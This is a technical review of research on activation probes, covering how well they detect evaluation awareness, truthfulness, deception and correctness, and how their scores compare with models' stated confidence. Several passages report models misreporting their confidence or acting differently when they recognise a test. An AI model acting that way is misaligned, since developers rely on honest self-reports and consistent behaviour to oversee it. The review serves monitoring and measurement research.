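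Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, found a similar result using models' answers instead of their activations. Hung used five prompt formats to ask eight models about outcomes such as shutdown and the loss of memory, then analysed the five models that gave enough usable answers. A model's ranking of the outcomes depended so much on the format that a coefficient of 0.80 would require about 38 formats. Hung wrote the paper during a research sprint and did not study probes, but the results suggest that large interactions between model and prompt are not limited to difference-of-means directions.

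### Choices that papers leave unstated

To reproduce published scores, Noël had to guess several settings, including which layers to search, whether to leave blank tokens out of the average, whether to shorten long prompts, and which characters to use for line breaks. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with the published description, and treated the version as a further facet. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. With the version fixed, the coefficient was 0.526, but it fell to 0.041 when the ranking also had to hold across versions. At one point, changing the line-break characters altered how the prompts split into tokens and reversed the sign of a main result.

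*MURANO* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for such experiments, reproduces a truth direction more successfully. It repeats Marks and Tegmark's intervention with the direction fitted on city facts and their negations, and closes 88% of the gap, compared with 85% in the original. Probe accuracies match less closely, differing by up to 10.5 percentage points across 24 comparisons.

How researchers pick the layer can also change a conclusion about a truth probe. Mishra and colleagues found that when medical text changed style, AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 if they chose the best layer for each style, but by 0.160 if they used the layer that was best on textbook prose.

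Training a probe adds another source of variation, the random seed, which a difference of means avoids. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports training each probe from 100 random seeds and keeping the one that did best on validation data. The paper describes chance in this selection as the main source of uncertainty in the probe's test performance.

### The best layer moves when the items change

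Manek reported that the best layer for detecting evaluation awareness is closer to the start of the network in larger models. In Qwen 2.5, it was 96% to 97% of the way through the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but only 2% to 3% of the way through those with 14 and 32 billion.

Noël tested how stable the best layer is by resampling the test items and finding the best layer again. In the median case, it moved across 26% of the layers, or about seven layers in a 28-layer model. The largest range was 83%. AUROC often has a nearly flat peak across layers, so changing a few items is enough to give a different layer the highest score.

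Noël's conclusion that the method cannot show whether the best layer moves with model size may be too strong. A range of 26% is too small to confuse a peak at 97% with one at 2%, so the objection is strongest for the models with much wider ranges. With the range for each model, we could tell how many of Manek's comparisons the objection affects.

AUROC can stay stable even when the best layer changes between runs. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that selects a few layers for judging whether a model has reasoned long enough to answer. Over ten runs, the selected sets overlapped by only 12% to 13% on average, yet AUROC hardly varied. Choosing the highest-scoring layer inflates its measured performance, but the effect can be small. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), it raised average accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019 compared with a layer chosen on separate data.

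A truth probe's best layer may be more stable when there is plenty of training data. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that the best layer was 64% to 80% of the way through the network in all seven sizes of Qwen2.5. The readout for one claim may still differ between two layers in that range.

### Telling the test prompts apart by their words

A high probe score for evaluation awareness may not mean that a model recognises tests. Noël trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only which words occur in a text, on a set of 400 testing and deployment prompts. Without any access to a language model, it separated the two types with an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. The testing prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, with words such as "choices" and "would", while the deployment prompts are real requests, with words such as "write" and "me".

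This classifier was trained on the labels of similar prompts and the probes were not, so the probes need not match its AUROC. But its score shows that a direction could score well by responding to format. Noël therefore tested meaningless directions. Manek's contrasting prompts pair each question with two different answers, one of which stands for a test. Noël swapped the two answers at random and recomputed the direction. The resulting directions scored 70% to 116% of the published values. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score of 0.190 was lower than the average for meaningless directions, 0.203 or 0.220 depending on the prompt format.

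A random direction can do this well because the two kinds of prompt differ in so many ways. Let δ be the difference between the two class averages and Σ the covariance matrix within the classes. Along a random direction, the squared distance between the averages, divided by the variance within the classes, is about

|δ|² / tr(Σ)

where tr(Σ) is the total variance over all dimensions. From this ratio, Noël predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and the measured value was 0.599. Taking the best layer and ignoring the sign raises the score further. Still, the choice of layer does not explain every published trend. When Noël subtracted what it alone would contribute, Chaudhary and colleagues' correlation with model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561.

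In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested the effect of format on probes in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests classified 94.5% of requests as tests after another model had rewritten them in a benchmark format. Rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect. The error fell to 7.2% with a second probe, whose training data contained both formats in both classes. However, this probe's test data came from the same four sources as its training data, so it may have learned to recognise the sources.

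How well words alone predict a truth probe's labels depends on the probe's data. A bag-of-words classifier can't separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Canada" if each name appears equally often in true and false statements. Honest and deceptive replies to different instructions are much easier to separate by their words.

### How well the figures hold up

The size of the interaction depends on how varied the prompts are. Noël deliberately wrote framings that differ in more than wording. A public leaderboard, a certification and a supervised trial are different kinds of test, and a model may represent them differently for good reason. Paraphrases of one framing would probably have produced a smaller interaction. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) states that prompt variants can be treated as interchangeable only if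 they all measure the same thing.

Noël replies that the correlations from both earlier studies fall within the range of the 36 pairs, but that range runs from −0.988 to +0.939, so almost any correlation would. The range doesn't show that other researchers' prompts vary as much as Noël's.

Some researchers already use several sets of prompts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares four difference-of-means directions, including one computed from 16 pairs of prompts and two computed from a single pair each. Averaging over many pairs should remove some of the variation that Noël measured, but the pairs may all share a style, and averaging would not remove its effect.

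The main estimate also rests on four models, which is very few for estimating the variance between models. Noël later repeated the experiment on two other model families.

| Family | Models | Range of correlations with size | Share of positive correlations | Model's share of variance | Eρ² | σ²_mw / σ²_mi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 | 13.4 |
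| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 | 7.7 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 | 2.1 |

(Noël recalculated the Qwen2.5 coefficient to make the rows comparable, so it is 0.012 here instead of 0.018.)

In every family, the interaction between model and wording is larger than the variance between models, and the choice of framing can reverse the trend. But the model's share of the variance is 16 times as large in OLMo-2 as in Qwen2.5, and five in six OLMo-2 correlations are positive, so the 0.8% figure does not apply to language models in general. The requirement of about nine wordings generalizes better, since OLMo-2's variances give ten, without the assumption that Noël needed for Qwen2.5.

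The result also depends on which families the analysis includes. When Noël added three SmolLM2 models to seven others, the coefficient for comparing families with one wording rose from 0.00002 to 0.640. Noël rejects the higher value because all the SmolLM2 models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of family from the effect of size.

Noël is the sole author and used an automated research agent throughout the analysis, so an independent replication would be valuable. The code and results are public, and the paper describes several mistakes. In one case, Noël changed a threshold after seeing the result and later restored it.

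### Models and claims as the object

Noël's percentages describe comparisons between models. They don't apply to checking stated confidence, because a person doing that usually has one model and is measuring many claims.

Suppose one model has an AUROC of 0.95 with template A and 0.90 with template B, and another has 0.90 with A and 0.95 with B. Their averages are equal, so the model's share of the variance is zero, and we can't tell from the scores which model is better. Yet within each model, true claims still usually receive higher readouts than false ones with either template. A model share of 0.8% therefore doesn't mean that the prompt determines 99.2% of the readout for a claim.

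*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) shows how much the choice of object matters. It uses the same theory but treats the individual item as the object and the model and prompt as facets. The prompt and its interaction with the model then account for little of the variance. The study compares only three prompting strategies and does not use probes, so its estimate of the prompt's share can't be applied to truth probes either.

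Noël did not estimate the interaction between claim and wording, which is the important one for a check on confidence. Uniform shifts in the readouts also matter, as they do with persona prompts, so the relevant coefficient would be Φ, with claims as the object of measurement.

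## Probe scores set against the confidence a model states

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a probe ranked a forecasting model's answers about as well as the model's stated confidence did, and the probe's calibration error was about half as large. Whether a developer can use the probe to correct the stated confidence depends on how the researchers chose the probe and on whether the probe score and the stated confidence estimate the same thing.

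### One forecasting model and 756 probes

The model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, reads a question about a news event, usually with five retrieved articles. It reasons in writing, then gives a short answer and its probability that the answer is right. The researchers collected ten replies to each of 302 test questions, or 3,020 in total. Stated probabilities below 0.5 were nearly calibrated, but those above 0.5 were too high. Answers given a probability of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those given 0.75 were right 44% of the time.

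The researchers trained 756 probes, one for every combination of 36 layers, seven end points in the reasoning and three pooling rules. One rule averages the activations over all tokens. Attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token. Covariance pooling computes products of learned features at each token and averages the products.

The probes ranked answers best in layers 18 to 24. Attention and covariance probes ranked answers about equally well, but the attention probes were persistently overconfident, so the pooling rule affected calibration more than ranking. The researchers chose a covariance probe at layer 21, read late in the reasoning, because that pooling rule and layer gave the highest AUROC in the grid. They scored the grid on the same 3,020 replies as in the main comparison, so the probe's figures are probably somewhat too good.

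Choosing the probe with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) would have been a mistake, because a probe can have a low ECE without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. The model answered about 37% of questions correctly on a version of this test set, so a probe that gave every answer a score of 0.37 would have an ECE near zero.

The probe remained better calibrated than stated confidence on new sources, but its own calibration got worse. Its ECE rose from 0.044 on the original test set to 0.064 on questions from Sky Sports and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.089 on the Sky Sports questions and 0.178 on the Al Jazeera questions. A probe readout of 0.7 therefore meant something different on Al Jazeera questions than on the original test set.

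The researchers repeated the comparison on two GLM models that had not been trained for this forecasting task. This time they chose the probes on separate validation data.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC | Probe ECE | Stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

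The calibration advantage is larger here, so test-set selection can't be the main reason for it. The ranking advantage is less certain for GLM-4.7-Flash, because its reasoning often contained a draft of the answer, which the probe could read. On the 423 usable replies without such a draft, the probe's AUROC was 0.055 higher, but the confidence interval included zero.

### Recalibrating the stated confidence

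These comparisons also favour the probe because it was trained on thousands of answers labelled right or wrong, with a loss function that rewards scores matching the share of right answers. The researchers used the model's stated confidence unadjusted. Applying Platt scaling to that confidence, using the same labels, could lower its expected calibration error (ECE).

The same paper includes a fairer comparison on competition mathematics, using a Qwen3-8B model trained to state calibrated confidence. The researchers recalibrated the stated confidence with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from stated to observed values. The recalibrated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 compared with 0.143. The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 compared with 0.865 for the best alternative, which was based on the probabilities of the tokens the model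 wrote.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on factual questions with two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They trained a linear probe on the last token before the answer, using TriviaQA, and applied it to three other sets of questions. For Qwen3-14B, the ECE of stated confidence ranged from 0.178 to 0.661 across the four sets, while the probe's ranged from 0.014 to 0.078.

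Recalibration closed this gap on TriviaQA, where Qwen3-14B's stated confidence reached an ECE of 0.013, compared with 0.015 for the probe. On the other three sets, the same recalibration left an average ECE of 0.274, compared with about 0.056 for the probe. The labels can therefore explain the probe's advantage on familiar questions but not on new ones. However, Xi and colleagues found that on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

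### Three ways of asking for confidence

Stated confidence also depends on how the experimenter asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters about their answers in three formats:

- Format A asks for a whole number from 0 to 100.
- Format B asks for one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea".
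- Format C lets the model answer or pass. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 2, and a pass scores 0.

If the formats measured one stable quantity, answers with high confidence in one format should also have high confidence in the others. The rank correlations were 0.126 between A and B, −0.069 between A and C, and 0.247 between B and C, all below the minimum of 0.60 that Ghosh and colleagues had set before the experiment.

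Part of the reason is that the models used little of the scale. In format A, 87% of the 15,000 responses were 90 or higher, which leaves few differences to rank. Format C also differs from the others in more than wording, because it asks the model to decide whether to answer. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points for answering, so it should answer when p is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of at least 90. They should have answered all of these if their decisions were based on the confidence they stated.

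Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found an even more compressed scale in Gemma 3 4B. On trivia questions, 97.7% of its stated confidences were at or near the maximum, and their AUROC was 0.554. Cacioli also trained probes at the first, middle and last layers and at two token positions (before the answer and at its last token). Every probe ranked answers better than the stated confidence did, but the layer mattered a great deal. The lowest AUROC was 0.619 at the first layer and the highest was 0.837 at the middle layer, both at the answer's last token.

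A probe's score and a model's stated confidence can therefore disagree because of how the confidence question is asked. If a model gives a confidence of 95 in format A but declines to answer in format C, a probe readout of 0.6 conflicts with the first response but is consistent with the second.

### Why a low ECE can hide poor discrimination

Stated confidence that barely varies can still look well calibrated. To separate the two properties, Ghosh and colleagues used a formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973 for weather forecasts. It starts from the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. After grouping N forecasts into bins, the formula splits the score into three parts:

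Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (n_b/N) · (p_b − y_b)²

resolution = Σ (n_b/N) · (y_b − y_all)²

uncertainty = y_all · (1 − y_all)

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b, p_b is their average, y_b is the share of right answers in the bin and y_all is the share overall. The equation is exact if the forecasts within each bin are equal. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. It is similar to ECE but uses squared gaps. Resolution measures how much the share of right answers differs between bins, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and answers, so no forecaster can change it.

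Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 40 of them right. One forecaster gives every answer a probability of 0.4 of being right. Another gives 0.8 to 50 answers, 35 of which are right, and 0.2 to the other 50, 5 of which are right.

| Made-up forecaster | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

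The constant forecaster has a perfect ECE but can't help anyone decide which answers to trust. The other forecaster is miscalibrated by 0.1 in both bins but is far more useful.

Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of this contrast on 842 questions for which they had all three confidence signals. The third signal, sampling agreement, is how often ten sampled answers to the same question agree.

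| Signal | ECE (10 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (format B) | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence and the probe do equally well on ECE, and sampling agreement does worst. Sampling agreement has the best Brier score, however, and stated confidence has the worst. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly, so the uncertainty term of the Brier score is about 0.202. Resolution offsets 16% of that term for stated confidence, 25% for the probe and 32% for sampling agreement.

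Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated each signal separately for every combination of model and task before comparing them, so the confidence values compared here are not the ones the models stated. In nine of the ten combinations behind the table, recalibrated stated confidence never exceeded 0.5. Recalibration moves a weak signal towards the average, which is why its ECE is low.

The same recalibration can make the two signals seem to agree more than they do. The correlation between stated confidence and the probe score over all test questions rose from 0.086 before recalibration to 0.83 after it, mostly because both signals now followed the average difficulty of each combination. If a model is right on 60% of trivia questions and 10% of hard mathematics problems, two signals that only separate trivia from mathematics will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated within each subject.

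### What the Qwen2.5 probes measured

These probes were trained to predict whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct, so the low correlation of 0.086 is not good evidence that the models misreport what they represent about correctness. For each question, Ghosh and colleagues sampled ten answers and computed their semantic entropy, which is high when the answers differ in meaning. They then labeled each question by whether its entropy was above or below the median. A question to which the model always gives the same wrong answer therefore gets the same label as one it always gets right.

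The probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written an answer, and some of them may have detected little more than the topic. As a baseline, Ghosh and colleagues trained a TF-IDF classifier, which uses only the words of the question and gives more weight to rarer ones. For each of 24 combinations of model and task, they found the earliest layer at which a probe reached an AUROC of 0.65 and stayed at or above it at the next layer tested. At that layer, the probe did no better than the text classifier in 12 of the 24 combinations, including 9 of the 11 that involved factual recall.

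At their best layers, all 24 probes beat the text classifier. This is partly a result of selection, because Ghosh and colleagues counted a combination only if a probe beat the classifier at some layer. The same baseline can help a developer interpret a gap between a probe's score and the model's stated confidence. If the words of the question predict the readout equally well, the gap may only show that the model states high confidence on a difficult topic.

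### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the two signals inside the model. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B in three ways: only to solve a problem, only to state how confident they were that they could solve it, and, in the joint prompt, to do both.

Miao and Ungar trained one linear probe to predict how often a model solves a problem in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence the model states. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating a confidence.

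A cosine near zero is weak evidence that the two probes read separate signals, because probes with orthogonal directions can still give correlated scores. The prompts also differ: the confidence prompt ends with "Confidence:", while the solving prompt ends with answer-format instructions. Poulis and colleagues found that adding an answer cue alone rotated truth directions by almost 90°. To address the first concern, Miao and Ungar compared sets of ten directions for each signal. The average angle between the sets was 76° to 80°, about the same as for random sets of that size. They do not report how strongly the two probes' scores correlate across questions, which would be more direct evidence.

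Miao and Ungar also computed difference-of-means directions for accuracy and stated confidence within the same prompt. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the two directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21. With the joint prompt, it was negative at all layers and reached −0.63 at layer 15. They call this reversal "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model treats the effort of solving a hard problem as a sign of confidence.

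The set-up makes that explanation doubtful. The joint prompt asks the model to rate its confidence before solving the problem, and the activations come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The reversal must therefore come from the request to solve the problem or from the different ending of the prompt. Either way, the relation between accuracy and stated confidence can change sign with the prompt, so a comparison made when the model only rates its confidence may not hold when it also answers.

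Adding the direction for stated confidence to Mistral-7B's activations changes the confidence the model states. On mathematics problems, the average stated confidence ranged from 23% to 99% depending on the strength of the intervention, compared with 65% without it.

### Confidence stored next to the answer

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might do so while answering and retrieve the result later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), mainly on Gemma 3 27B, which has about 60 layers. The prompt contained a trivia question and the model's answer, followed by a line break and a request for a confidence label that ended with a colon. Because attention is causal, the activation at the line break can't reflect the request that follows it. If that activation already determines the later label, the model computed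 its confidence before reaching the request.

Several interventions indicated that it does:

- Adding a direction for high or low confidence at the line break changed the label, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the same kind of change worked best at layers 30 to 35. At the token just after the line break, it had no effect.
- Replacing the answer's token embeddings with averages made the model choose the lowest label. Restoring the original activation at the line break, at a single layer, brought back part of the confidence.
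- Copying the line-break activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the label, and the reverse raised it. Copying between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect.

The copying experiment is the strongest evidence, because the recipient's question and answer stayed the same. Restoring one position recovered only part of the confidence, so Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also use other routes. They also found that the stored signal predicts stated confidence better than the answer's token probabilities alone, which suggests the signal includes some evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

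This complicates the advice to read a probe at the last answer token or the token after it. Both come before the stated confidence, so its words can't affect the activation, but Gemma stores the confidence it will later state at the token after the answer. Adding the confidence direction at the last answer token also changed the label. A probe at either token could therefore reach a low error partly by picking up the confidence Gemma is about to state, and its agreement with that statement would then not be independent evidence.

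It is not known how much a correctness probe relies on this stored signal. Miao and Ungar's findings suggest that a probe need not rely on the signal much, but they read activations before the answer, when the model could only estimate its chance of success. An experimenter could settle this for a given probe by copying the line-break activation between questions, as Kumaran and colleagues did, and checking whether the probe's readout changes along with the label.

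### After a user disputes the answer

A probe's score and the model's stated confidence can agree on the first answer but diverge later in the conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Qwen2.5-7B answered trivia questions, and a simulated user then challenged each answer and proposed a wrong one. The probe read the average last-layer activation over the answer tokens. It was trained to predict correctness from first answers only and was not retrained on later ones. The table covers 195 questions, and the probe was scored on questions left out of its training.

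| Measure | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 0.848 | 0.649 | 0.118 | 0.260 |
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.375 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.220 | 0.203 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.230 | 0.411 |

Before a one-message challenge from the user, the probe ranked answers clearly better than stated confidence did, but afterwards it ranked them somewhat worse. Stated confidence was far too low both times. It averaged 0.28 before the challenge, when 59% of answers were right, and 0.10 afterwards, when 44% were right. P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true, ranked answers as well after the challenge as before.

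The study suggests that the frozen probe tracks whether the model sticks to its answer. When the user only asked the model to answer again, the probe's readout rose by 0.32 on average for wrong answers that stayed wrong, although nothing had made them more likely to be right. Across all questions, the model's stated confidence fell by 0.10 after the same message.

The rise may partly reflect the new context instead of persistence, because every second answer follows a longer dialogue and the probe was trained only on first answers. On questions left out of training, the rise was smaller in Llama-3-8B (0.20) and disappeared or reversed in Mistral-7B and Phi-4. Stated confidence dropped after every kind of message only in Qwen2.5-7B. The disagreement between measures recurs across models, so a gap that opens during a conversation does not show which measure to believe.

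### What a gap can mean

Suppose a model states 90% for an answer and a probe returns 0.55. The model may be misreporting, meaning its activations contain usable evidence of a likely error that the stated number does not reflect. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* takes this view and describes overconfidence as mainly a failure of self-report. The probes' good calibration and their response to changes in the evidence both support this view. When the researchers removed a news article from the prompt or inserted a misleading one, the probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of 1,792 cases. It usually did so even when the written reasoning did not reflect the change.

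A probe can predict a model's errors even if the model has not recognised them. The probe is trained on the model's activations together with thousands of labels showing which answers were wrong, and the model never had those labels. If the model usually answers questions about court dates incorrectly, a probe can learn to score those answers low from an activation that encodes only the topic.

The gap may also come from probe error. Any of the influences from earlier experiments, such as an unfamiliar template, an irrelevant passage or a persona, could have moved the readout to 0.55 while the model's chance of being right stayed at 90%.

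The probe score and the stated confidence may instead both be reasonable estimates of different quantities. Xi and colleagues found that their probe mostly separates questions the model can answer from those it can't. Its AUROC for ranking right and wrong answers to the same question was only about 0.65 for Qwen3-14B and 0.64 for Ministral. Such a probe is closer to estimating the model's chance of answering the question correctly than to estimating whether a particular answer is right. The probe on the forecasting model may be similar, since probes using only the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.76. Xi and colleagues also cite evidence that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit or withhold an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

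Labelled outcomes help to tell these cases apart. A developer can take answers with the same stated confidence, divide them by readout and count how many are right. In this made-up example, the model stated 90% for 200 answers:

| Readout | Answers | Right, if the probe adds information | Right, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or higher | 120 | 102 (85%) | 85 (71%) |
| Below 0.7 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 57 (71%) |

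Either way, 142 of the 200 answers are right, so 90% was too high on average. If the shares differ as in the third column, a low readout gives good reason to distrust a stated 90%. If the shares are equal, the gap for a single answer doesn't help predict whether that answer is right, even if the probe has the lower ECE. This test does not show why the gap exists. To establish misreporting, a researcher would also have to show that the signal the probe reads is available to the process that produces the statement, for instance by intervening on that signal as Kumaran and colleagues did.

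A probe can agree with a model's stated confidence when the answer is wrong, because both may rely on a false belief or a false source. Xi and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions in four different orders and looked at those on which the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Every source of confidence stayed high on these questions, with averages from 0.65 to 0.89, and the probe's average was 0.67. In the forecasting study, the model relied on a planted false article on more than 80% of questions.

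### Training a model to state its probe score

A developer who trusts the probe may want the model to state the probe's score, since users of a text interface can't read activations. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned a model to do this. They sampled reasoning and answers from the original model, scored each sample with the probe, and replaced every confidence number in the text with that score. They then trained the base version of the same model on the edited text.

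The new model's stated confidence was much more reliable. On the three sets of questions outside its training topic, the ECE for Qwen3-14B fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Its stated confidence was also closer to the probe's scores. On the quarter of answers where the original model had been most overconfident relative to the probe, the two differed by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.59 for a control model trained on the original stated numbers.

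After such training, agreement between the probe and the statement is no longer evidence that an answer is right. Suppose that before training the two agree to within 0.1 on 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Agreement then doubles the odds that an answer is right. If training raises both shares to 95%, agreement leaves the odds unchanged. The stated number may still be informative, since it now reflects the probe's estimate, but for the same reason the probe cannot independently check it. For example, comparing the two would not reveal the confident misconceptions, which neither the probe nor the model trained on it detected.

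Miao and Ungar achieved a similar match without training. They calibrated their accuracy probe's prediction for each question and then steered the model's activations until it stated roughly that number, so here too the stated confidence agrees with the probe by design. The ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B.

Training on a different target avoids direct copying. Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state the share of ten sampled answers to a question that were right. The planned version failed because it kept only questions whose most frequent answer was right, so almost every example had high confidence. When Cacioli included all the questions, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.554 to 0.774, but the model almost always gave either 5% or 95%. Answers given 5% confidence were right 22% of the time and those given 95% were right 77% of the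 time, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. The model's accuracy also fell from 57% to 50%.

Cacioli cautions that this result does not show that the model's underlying ability to assess itself changed, because training may only have attached new numbers to its answers. A correctness probe would still be a partly separate check on such a model, although the probe and the model would both depend on the same labels for what counts as right. It is also unknown whether training a model to state its probe's score strengthens or damages the signal that the probe reads, a question *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* leaves for later experiments.

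## Which choices can be fixed, and what variation remains

Suppose a model's stated confidence in an answer is 95% and a probe returns 0.70. Before treating the gap as a warning, a developer needs to know how much the 0.70 would have changed with another reasonable layer, token position or prompt wording. The developer can fix some of these choices once. Others depend on whoever writes the text, so the developer can only average over several versions or allow for the variation.

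| Choice | What a developer can do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Fix it, using data with negations and several templates | Probes by Poulis and colleagues were near perfect on plain city facts from layer 4, but ranked negated ones backwards up to layer 10 |
| Token or pooling rule | Fix it: the last token of the exact answer, or the full stop that ends a statement | Orgad and colleagues got a higher AUROC at the last answer token than at the end of the reply in 38 of 40 comparisons |
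| Template | Fix it if the developer writes the prompt, otherwise average over several | Frozen probes lost AUROC when Poulis and colleagues added a question and an answer cue |
| Paraphrase | Average over several | Frozen medical probes lost about 0.10 AUROC when Mishra and colleagues changed the style of the text |
| Preceding text | Neither, if the text bears on the claim | Relevant premises should move a readout, but in the tests of Schouten and colleagues irrelevant ones moved it too |
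| Pipeline details | Fix them and publish them | Twelve versions of one procedure accounted for 27.5% of the variance in Noël's scores |

### Repeatable readouts and correct ones

Fixing a choice makes readouts repeatable, but it doesn't show that the choice was right. A frozen probe returns the same score whenever it is run on the same text, even at a layer where its scores for negated facts are reversed. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example from language models that grade answers. In a pilot with 20 responses, the judge model gave the same scores in two runs, so the reliability coefficient was 1.000. A bad judge could have had the same coefficient if its scores were equally repeatable.

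A model may also have many directions that work. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a probe to detect deceptive arguments, removing each probe's direction from the activations before training the next. They found 20 usable directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. Two developers could therefore each fix a direction that works and still get different readouts for the same claim.

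A rule based on depth narrows the range of layers to search but does not identify the best one. Cho and colleagues tested eight models with at least 1 billion parameters on TruthfulQA and found the best layer 46% to 75% of the way through the network, which is layers 15 to 24 in a 32-layer model. In a test planned in advance, Noël tried a different rule that excludes layers at both ends of the network. The estimated effect on the reliability of model comparisons ranged from −0.283 to +0.244, so the rule could have helped or hurt.

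The data used to choose a layer should not be used in the final test. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the probe in the main comparison for GLM-4.7-Flash had an AUROC of 0.768, while another probe from the same sweep reached 0.790. Choosing the higher-scoring probe after seeing the results would have added 0.022. Cho and colleagues found no such inflation in two models, but the search they explicitly describe varies the number of dimensions the probe uses, not the layer.

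A rule for choosing which token to probe should be based on the type of token rather than its distance from the end. Jayabahu points out that chat templates differ in length, so the third token from the end may be a punctuation mark in one model and a formatting marker in another.

The template wording that works best on average may not be best for a given model. *Did you lie?* (2026) trained separate probes on a model's replies to three versions of a follow-up question, which asked whether it had lied, whether it had been honest and whether it had given a truthful answer. The probes' median balanced accuracies (the mean of the accuracies on lies and on honest replies) were 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79 respectively. But the second and third versions did better than the first on some models, such as Qwen 3.5 4B, and worse on others, such as DeepSeek-V3.2.

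Preceding text is the hardest to handle, because the probe should respond to some of it. If a developer averaged a forecast's readout over prompts with and without a relevant news article, the average would obscure the change the probe should detect. It is better to score the claim in the context the model had, and to use irrelevant passages only to measure how much they disturb the readout.

Pipeline details such as prompt formatting are easy to hold constant but also easy to overlook. Noël found that the code for an earlier study contained two prompt formats, with no record of which had produced the published scores. One of four models scored clearly above meaningless directions with the first format, and two other models did with the second. Liu and colleagues found that reading attention heads instead of the residual stream raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks by at least 3 points, so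 a report should also state which activations the probe reads.

### Combining several layers

A developer can avoid depending on one layer by combining probes from several. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does this with six linear probes that detect falsehoods, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of the network's depth. In a 32-layer model, these are layers 10, 13, 18, 21, 26 and 29. Each probe has its own weights and divides the activations by their typical length at that layer to make the scales comparable. The relative depths are the same for every model, so developers don't have to search for the best layer.

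According to Liu and colleagues, a 2023 method by Sky CH-Wang and colleagues already trained a probe at every layer and combined them all. Liu and colleagues consider most of this information redundant, so their own probe reads only selected attention heads.

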